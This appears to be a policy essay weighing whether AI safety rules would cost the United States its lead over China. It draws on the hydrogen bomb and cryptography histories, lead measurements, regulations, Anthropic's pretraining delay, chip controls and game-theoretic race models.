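The Soviet test of 1949 led to a secret debate in Washington over whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and physicists expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs that fell on Japan. Supporters, led by the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Soviet Union was bound to build one. They argued that forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

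The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. They met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the bomb, because its power had no upper limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same promise. They thought Americans could probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

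The advisers thought the Soviet Union might develop a hydrogen bomb anyway. The six wrote that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

Their proposal would have let research continue. They wanted more atomic bombs, and they supported tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. American scientists would therefore have kept learning about fusion, whereas the kind of ban Reynolds feared would have stopped them from doing so.

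President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, and about six weeks later ordered an all-out programme. Hirsch and Mathews show that he had committed the country to a design that did not work. Teller planned to use an atomic bomb to light one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Calculations in 1950 showed that this would need enormous amounts of tritium, a rarer form, and that the deuterium would probably lose heat too fast to keep burning. Making each kilogram of tritium meant giving up about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

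In early 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it, and Teller proposed doing this with the bomb's radiation. The United States tested this two-stage design on 1 November 1952 in a device called Mike, which released energy equal to 10 million tons of TNT.

### York's counterfactual

York developed the argument further in his 1976 book *The Advisors*, asking what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice and the Soviet Union had not held back. He assumed that the Soviet Union would still have tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, as it did, releasing about 400 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The United States would not have been behind, because it had tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons in November 1952. But York thought the Soviet test would have alarmed Washington into a crash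 programme, with better computers and more knowledge of fusion than it had in 1950.

| | First American test of several megatons | First comparable Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have been somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought a few months would not have mattered, because a country typically needs years after a first test to build a large number of weapons, and American factories had the advantage. The Soviet Union probably had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States in the mid-1950s.

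York also saw a chance, well under 50 percent, that delay would have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev agree to do without the bomb altogether. He thought the chance of such an agreement was worth a small risk.

His estimate of the American recovery is open to challenge. In a secret 1952 history that Hirsch and Mathews obtained, the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that the successful design "came about by a series of accidents", including a test device that happened to use radiation to carry energy. The United States planned that test in response to the Soviet bomb of 1949. Without the test, Teller and Ulam might have taken longer to find the design after 1953 than they took after 1950. But Soviet and British scientists also found the design, so the discovery can't have depended entirely on luck.

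### What Sakharov and the Russian archives add

Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his *Memoirs* he wrote that Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and would have gone ahead, taking an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. Eisenhower and Sagdeev (1990) note in *Sakharov in His Own Words* that Sakharov felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer in their dispute over the hydrogen bomb, which embarrassed many of his admirers.

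Sakharov's judgement is strong evidence that mutual restraint was unlikely while Stalin lived. It weakens York's main argument much less, because York already assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. His argument depends on how quickly the Soviet Union would then have succeeded.

The archives partly support Sakharov. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996), a history by a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, shows that Soviet scientists had been studying fusion weapons since 1945 and that the government made the work official in 1948. But the leaders did not act on a favourable report from their scientists in mid-1949. *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that they took up the subject within four days of Truman's announcement and ordered development on 26 February 1950. Truman's decision therefore seems to have set the date of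 the order, but it probably did not create the ambition to build the weapon, since Beria had been busy with the first atomic bomb and had reason to turn to the next one.

York suspected that the Americans had also helped the Soviet designers by testing Mike, because radioactive debris in the air carries traces of how a bomb worked. Hirsch and Mathews developed this idea. They report that the Americans gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that the British learned the key to the design from it. Bethe thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet equivalent were about what the Soviet designers would have needed to do the same with Mike's debris.

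Records opened after the Cold War contradict this account of Mike. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) concludes from them that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike and were not sure it had been a fusion bomb. Bravo, an American test of 15 megatons on 1 March 1954, spurred them. Goncharov explains that they had just given up on Teller's original design, which they knew partly from Fuchs, and could not make their own single-stage bomb much bigger. They inferred from Bravo's size that a better design existed, and a two-stage design was the only option left. They worked it out in March and April 1954.

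So York was right that American tests sped up the Soviet program, although he identified the wrong test. He may have overestimated how long the Soviet Union would have been delayed without them. Six weeks before Bravo, Sakharov and a colleague had sketched a two-stage bomb, and they mainly lacked the idea of using radiation to compress the second stage. If they had thought of that on their own within about a year, the Soviet test would have come in 1956 or 1957, close to York's worst case.

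The Soviet Union also had an advantage that York could not have fully known about. Its designers chose early to use a solid fusion fuel made with a particular form of lithium and organised production from 1950, while the Americans did not start building a plant for it until May 1952. An American programme that began in 1953 would probably have had to build this industry in a hurry. The Soviet lead in usable hydrogen bombs might then have lasted longer than its lead in tests, perhaps a year or two, though the United States would still have had thousands of atomic bombs.

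The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on which tests one compares. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) disputes the common claim that the Soviet Union was barely ten months behind, which comes from comparing the American Mike test with the Soviet bomb of August 1953. The Soviet Union did not test a design like Mike's until three years after Mike. But Mike weighed more than 50 tons, and no bomber could have dropped it. Counting from Bravo, a later test of a design that the Americans could readily adapt for aircraft, the lead was about twenty months.

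### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography is based on mathematical ideas, which can be copied without a material like uranium. Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. From 1954 American law treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it without permission was a crime.

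Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way round this. Each person could have a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which was needed to decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon developed a practical method, now called RSA after their initials.

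RSA can be worked through by hand with small numbers. Multiplying the primes 3 and 11 gives 33, and the public key is 33 and the exponent 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The private key is the exponent 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the private key, but nobody had a practical way to do this for numbers hundreds of digits long.

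The NSA resisted, and in 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break the export law. The researchers published anyway. The government could still slow the use of the idea by requiring American companies to weaken the encryption they sold abroad. This lasted until the late 1990s, when a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech and the Clinton administration loosened the rules.

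Secrecy had already failed to preserve a lead once by then. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, had found essentially the same method as RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but the American academics found it independently about four years after Cocks did.

A secret in cryptography lasted much longer. By 1974 designers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made the new American encryption standard resistant to it. They kept quiet at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish the method until about 1990. The NSA used its knowledge without outsiders noticing, whereas a 15-megaton bomb test is impossible to hide.

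### What makes a lead last

Cost and scarce materials delay states trying to catch up, but they did not stop the Soviet Union, a large state that spent enormous sums on the bomb even though the Second World War had ruined it. Smaller or poorer states face a much higher barrier, which is one reason few states have built nuclear weapons.

This is a problem for Reynolds's argument, because the cheap tools he expected to defeat a ban on nanotechnology would also make it hard for a rogue state to keep the technology to itself. Once other states knew it worked, they could use the same tools. They would start late, especially if a ban had kept them from training scientists, so the rogue state's monopoly would be most dangerous in its first months. It would last only if the rogue state struck quickly or the others had lost the skills to follow.

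Stolen secrets are most useful when they describe something that works. Fuchs's report on the plutonium bomb let Soviet designers copy a tested weapon. His reports on the hydrogen bomb included the idea of compression by radiation, but the Americans had not yet understood its importance. The Soviet scientists who read the reports didn't understand it either, and they spent years on a design that could not work.

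Knowing that a technology is possible helps some states more than others. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while France took more than eight, although both knew that others had succeeded. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he could not explain the Chinese speed, but he thought the French had been worse at collecting debris from other countries' tests.

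A state that wants to coerce others with a new weapon usually has to show that it has one, which also shows rivals that the weapon is possible. A hidden lead can last longer, as with differential cryptanalysis and Soviet biological weapons, but it is useful mainly for spying or surprise.

None of these holders tried to stop its rivals by force. The United States could have bombed Soviet reactors and mines before 1949, but chose not to. Its monopoly therefore shows how quickly a determined rival catches up when the leader lets it. Drexler warned about a leader that would not let rivals catch up, and no state has yet used a weapons monopoly that way.

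## Whether AI rules would cost a country its lead

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Its lead over China in AI is a matter of months, so a delay that would hardly have mattered in 1946 could now decide which country is ahead. In July 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks cited China's progress as a reason against heavy regulation of AI, NDTV reported. His argument is easier to test than most earlier versions of it, because several organisations now measure the lead and forecasters have begun to estimate how many months particular rules would shorten it by.

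### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. American models have held the top score since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap narrows when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then widens until the next one. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in July 2025, scored 145, slightly above what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored four months earlier. In December DeepSeek released a model that scored about the same as Qwen3. By then the nearest American equivalent, OpenAI's o4-mini, was more than seven months old. The scores have a margin of error of about three points either way. The best American models took nearly four months to gain three points in mid-2025, so the estimated gap for any single Chinese model could be off by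 several months.

CAISI, the American government centre that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, used a method borrowed from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. Each extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

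The gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 varied greatly between tests. DeepSeek's model solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics competition, and GPT-5.5 solved them all. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is the more informative of the two because companies cannot train their models on a test they have never seen.

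Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. At hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a similar result from Britain's AI Security Institute, which put the leading open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

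A four-month gap can still mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are moving fast. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent American models.

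### Why other measures show almost no gap

As evidence that the American lead was vanishing, Abiri cites a fall from 9.3% to 1.7%, which Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's researchers wrote in the 2026 edition that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But they put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, slightly larger than the 1.7% Abiri cites.

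These percentages come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top scores there are around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, meaning voters prefer the American model in roughly 56% of comparisons. That is a narrow lead, but the votes measure how well a model pleases users who ask ordinary questions. A model that is much better at breaking into computers or doing research may gain few votes for it.

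Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found something similar on LiveBench, a set of regularly updated test questions. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% by October, when its newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. DeepSeek may really be catching up, or the test may be too easy to separate the best models, as the mathematics competition was.

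Results on harder tests do not show the gap closing. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported Epoch's estimate that China's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the American side 65 points and the Chinese side 47. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted in May that the trend is disputed, with CAISI's figures showing the gap widening and Artificial Analysis's showing it holding steady.

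| Who measured | What they compared | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | many tests combined | since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index | users' votes | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | nine tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | overall ability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| AISI | hacking, open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
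| Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench | October 2026 | 3% |
| Epoch, reported by Ahmed | GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in months are more useful here because a rule causes delay. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lead in released models. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies use their models in-house before releasing them, which brings the lead to about nine months.

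### What the rules demand

The three main sets of AI rules differ less in how strict they are than in what they restrict.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules on powerful models | AI Act, in force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | no federal statute; California's SB 53 since January 2026 | rules on generative AI services since August 2023 |
| Whom they cover | companies offering such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public |
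| Main duties | document the model; above the threshold, test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | publish safety plans and report critical incidents; protection for whistleblowers | pass a security assessment and register the algorithm |
| Official approval before launch | no | no | yes, in effect |
| Everyday uses | some banned, such as social scoring; duties in stages for uses such as hiring and lending | state laws and ordinary liability | visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 |

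Of the three, only China requires approval before launch. But the assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot might say, including politically forbidden statements, and the rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. While Baidu waited for approval, its engineers could keep training the next model.

The labelling duty has even less to do with developing the most advanced models. A company has to mark an AI-generated picture both where viewers can see it and in the file's hidden data. The task is the same however capable the model is, so it takes a leading laboratory almost no research time.

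California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European one, so it covers fewer models. The Californian law does not stop a company from training or releasing any model, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public share sale in November 2026.

### What the present rules cost

The existing duties on frontier models probably reduce the United States' lead very little, mainly because the leading companies already do most of what the laws require. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major laboratories already test their models before release and use outside testers. He also reports that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. Writing a second document takes lawyers and some staff time, but it does not require a company to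 stop training models.

Rules that ask companies to do what they already do cost little to follow, but they also change little. Mowshowitz worries that a company could easily game a required risk report, and that official tests might carry no consequences.

Costs are easier to find for everyday uses of AI. The European Commission estimated when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its price. That may matter to a small firm selling software that sorts job applications, and a government could reasonably worry about slower adoption of AI. But the cost falls on products built with existing models. It would affect frontier development only indirectly, if weaker sales left the leading companies with less money for training.

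No European company is at the frontier, but Europe's rules for frontier models can hardly be the cause. The French company Mistral released a model in May 2025 that scored 135 in Epoch's data, more than four points below a Chinese model released the week before. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began three months later. Mistral may have been preparing for them, since the Act became law in 2024, but preparing documents is a poor explanation for a gap that large.

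Longer delays have come from companies' own decisions to hold models back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" over other companies. Holding back a finished model does not slow research inside the company, so the United States may have lost much less of its lead than Anthropic did.

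### Rules that would take months

Some proposed rules are stricter. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with evaluators given nearly as much access as employees. He also called for governments to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, and proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. The aim is to stop AI development from accelerating out of control once AI systems do most of the research.

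The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much the waiting period would delay AI progress (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

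The rule keeps the best model out of the laboratory for two months at a time. The resulting delay is longer than two months because the rule applies again to each improvement, and each late improvement delays the next. But the delay is much shorter than one might expect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

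A 126-day delay is about four months, so if Chinese companies kept their pace, it would shrink a seven-month lead to three months and a nine-month lead to five. The United States would still be ahead, but a second delay of the same length would erase most or all of the remaining lead. Lifland thinks that reducing the danger to a very low level would require slowing down for many years, which is far longer than the lead. It therefore looks as if the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period alone and stay ahead, but the period may be too short to achieve what Lifland wants.

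The effect of rules that limit computing power is harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that ChinaTalk cites, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relationship holds, a rule that halved the computing power of American laboratories would shorten their lead by about three months, and one that cut it to a quarter would shorten it by more than six. These are rough figures from past trends, and they would be too low if the lost computing power also slowed the discovery of better methods.

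### Anthropic's six-week delay

A real delay helps check these estimates. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six months to a year.

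The effect is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland reports that the six-week delay would move the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figure is this small because of how the model works. It treats AI development as a loop in which AI systems speed up research and the research produces better AI systems. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, explains that computing power grows along a fixed path, at about 180% a year, whatever happens in the laboratory. Anthropic kept its chips, staff and existing models during the delay, and its other research went on. In the model, the delay therefore removes only the extra help that the new AI system would have given researchers for six weeks. If that help would have made research about 6% faster, six weeks without it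 would set research back by two and a half days.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. When ronbodkin slowed the rate at which AI learns to judge which research has real value, the date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. Because changing one assumption can shift the forecast by 20 months, the model cannot establish to within a day how much time a delay would lose. It does give good reason to think that postponing one stage of training sets progress back by far less than six weeks when everything else continues.

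Anthropic may have lost time to more than the six-week pause. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to safety work. The estimate of two to three days does not include that move or Anthropic's trial of a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects would cause a delay of two to four weeks if the company continued it through the whole period of rapid progress.

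A company's delay is still much weaker evidence than a national rule would be. The United States keeps its lead as long as any American company is in front, and when Anthropic slows down, OpenAI and Google can carry on. A national rule would bind them all and slow the whole frontier. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore have almost no effect on the country's lead even if it badly hurt the company, so it doesn't show that a law would be harmless.

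Anthropic also chose the timing, whereas a law could take effect at an inconvenient time. Another commenter on the same post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks refining those anyway. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day that training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed a new model "for more than a month". The blog accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a share prospectus is a legal risk.

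WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise is weak evidence about whether investors saw the delay as costly. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company at the close, which forced funds to buy its shares.

### Chip controls as regulation that favours the regulator

Unlike most of the rules above, an export control slows another country rather than the one that imposes it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia and other American companies lose sales, but American laboratories can buy as many chips as they can afford. The burden of this unequal regulation falls mainly on the rival, and a government can use the months it gains to offset the delay from its domestic rules. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei makes roughly this case, arguing that the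 United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten the chip controls.

The controls left a large gap because Chinese companies that could not import chips could rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required an American licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The sixteenfold American advantage in computing power is measured against a Chinese total that includes what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, so the advantage should grow if the government enforces the rule well. Renting chips is easier to hide than importing them, though, since a customer can use a foreign subsidiary's name.

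Some evidence suggests that the chip shortage hurts. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it lacked chips. The Business Times reported in November, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses rented American chips entirely. That delay would be serious for a company whose models are about half a year behind, but it is a forecast, and Moonshot may find other suppliers.

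Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, is more doubtful about the controls. According to Mint, he thinks Chinese researchers are getting better at making models run well on the hardware they have, which could weaken the restrictions. Epoch's long record is consistent with both views. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind through more than three years of controls, so the controls have not stopped Chinese progress or obviously widened the gap, but the gap might have closed without them.

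### What China gains by following

The controls have not done more partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Besides using distillation, followers can copy methods that the leader has already proved and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation alone recovers about six and a half months of the 13-month lead that the American advantage in computing power should provide. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch measures.

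Some of this learning is on a very large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese distillation campaigns had conducted about 16 million exchanges with its models, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

American companies have begun to close this route as well. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect anyone harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence points to a fall of 90% to 99% in the data distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. But resellers in China still offer access to American models through foreign proxies, and users who have a model write software can still see the code and the steps the model took. Chinese laboratories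 can run that code, keep what works and train on it.

ChinaTalk's case that Chinese companies would slow down with American ones depends on their copying American models through distillation. If the United States blocked distillation completely, its lead might grow towards 13 months, but Chinese companies would then advance at their own speed however slowly American ones moved. A waiting period that delayed American companies by four months would shorten the lead by the full four, leaving nine. If distillation continued as before, the lead would start at about seven months, and the same rule would leave between three and seven, depending on how far the slowdown spread to China. On these figures, the United States would keep a longer lead after acting alone if it blocked distillation first, even though each month of delay would shorten that lead by more.

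## Whether falling behind is worse than going ahead

A government that knows roughly how many months a rule would set it back still has to decide whether to accept the delay. Reynolds thought the greater danger was a rival holding the technology alone. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe whoever built it. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models for comparing these dangers.

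### Racing to the precipice

Many later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

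A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by about ε/μ, and it gains s × e from winning instead of another team. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).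 If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 would each choose 0.5, and the race would end in disaster half the time.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
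| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams raise the danger, and so, more surprisingly, does knowing where the other teams stand. When every team knows this, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be, because a more careful leader would tempt the team behind to cut its own precautions and overtake. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 therefore allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. This is a mathematical version of Drexler's advice to keep a comfortable lead.

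The model assumes that the first AI gives its builders a lasting monopoly, which the nuclear case makes doubtful. It also assumes that every team chooses its safety level freely, so it does not directly show whether one state should hold back while its rival races.

### One state's choice in numbers

Suppose state B will race whatever state A does. A has an 80% chance of finishing first if it races too and a 50% chance if it holds back. A state that races and finishes first has a 20% risk of an accident, while A's risk is 5% if it holds back and still finishes first. A values a safe win of its own at 1, an accident at 0, and a safe win by B at b, which is the same as Armstrong and colleagues' 1 − e.

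- **Racing:** A wins safely with a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and B does so with a chance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Racing is worth 0.64 + 0.16b.
- **Holding back:** A wins safely with a chance of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and B does so with a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Holding back is worth 0.475 + 0.40b.

Racing and holding back are equally good for A when 0.24b = 0.165, which makes b about 0.69. A should hold back if it thinks B's safe win is worth more than about 69% of its own, and race if less. Holding back cuts the total chance of an accident only from 20% to 12.5%, because B still races and finishes first 50% of the time.

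The value of b depends on how bad an accident would be as well as on how bad B is. Imagine three officials who agree that an American win would be worth +100 and a Chinese win −100. The first thinks an accident would mean extinction and values it at −1,000. On a scale from 0 for the accident to 1 for an American win, the Chinese win is at 900/1,100, so b is 0.82 and this official should want to hold back. The second values the accident at −200, which makes b 0.33, and should want to race. The third expects a laboratory leak that the country would recover from and values it at −50. For that official b is negative, because a Chinese win would be worse than the accident.

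The value of b also depends on how long B's lead would last. If A would catch up before B could use its lead, B's win does A little harm and b is close to 1. The Soviet lead in biological weapons would be an example, since it brought little military advantage. In the "utter helplessness" that Reynolds describes, b is near 0 or negative.

People can also agree on b and disagree about the probabilities. Changing one of them at a time moves the threshold a long way:

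| Change to the example | A should hold back if b is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Holding back still leaves A a 70% chance of being first | 0 (and somewhat below) |
| Holding back lowers A's accident risk only to 15% | 0.90 |
| Racing carries a 10% accident risk | 0.91 |
| Racing carries a 40% accident risk | 0.03 |
| B takes more care when A holds back, and its risk falls to 10% | 0.57 |

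Abiri's claim that good rules cause little delay belongs in the second row. That row changes the result most, since A should then hold back even if a rival's victory would be as bad as an accident. A light testing rule in a country with a lead of several months may well be such a case. McBride and Thierer, who play down the dangers of AI, are closer to the 10% risk row, and Scher and colleagues are beyond the 40% row. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubt that China is racing supports the last row. Settling whether China is dangerous would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

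### When holding back alone makes sense

In the example, A's caution makes A's own win safer. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and finishing first is worth more than finishing second. Unlike in the example, if either country accelerates, both bear the same cost, whoever wins.

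Suppose that first place is worth 100 points, second place is worth 40, and a country at the normal pace beats an accelerating one 30% of the time. Accelerating against a cautious rival then gains a country 12 points, minus the shared loss from a possible catastrophe. If that loss is more than 12 points, neither country wants to accelerate first. But if a country expects its rival to accelerate, it expects to bear the loss whatever it does, so accelerating is better however large the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, in which players race as if there were no risk.

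This assumption changes the answer in the worked example. If B's racing exposes everyone to a 20% risk even when A finishes first, holding back is worth only 0.40 + 0.40b, so racing is better for any b below 1.

Which assumption is right depends on the technology. The winner's caution would matter a great deal if the first powerful AI could stop later ones from going wrong, but less if B's system could still escape control after A had succeeded. Neither assumption fits engineered pathogens well, because a leak from either country's laboratories could reach both. Two careless laboratories are more dangerous than one, so closing one helps even if the other stays open. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

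*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) returns to the older assumption that only the winner's precautions count. In its model, a state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, a state should pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe would be at least about nine times as bad as victory is good, with both compared to losing the race without a catastrophe.

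That corresponds to a b of 0.90 in the worked example. It is higher than 0.69 mainly because pausing lowers the state's chance of winning by more here, from 50% to 18%. If the rival paused too, a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as victory is good would be enough.

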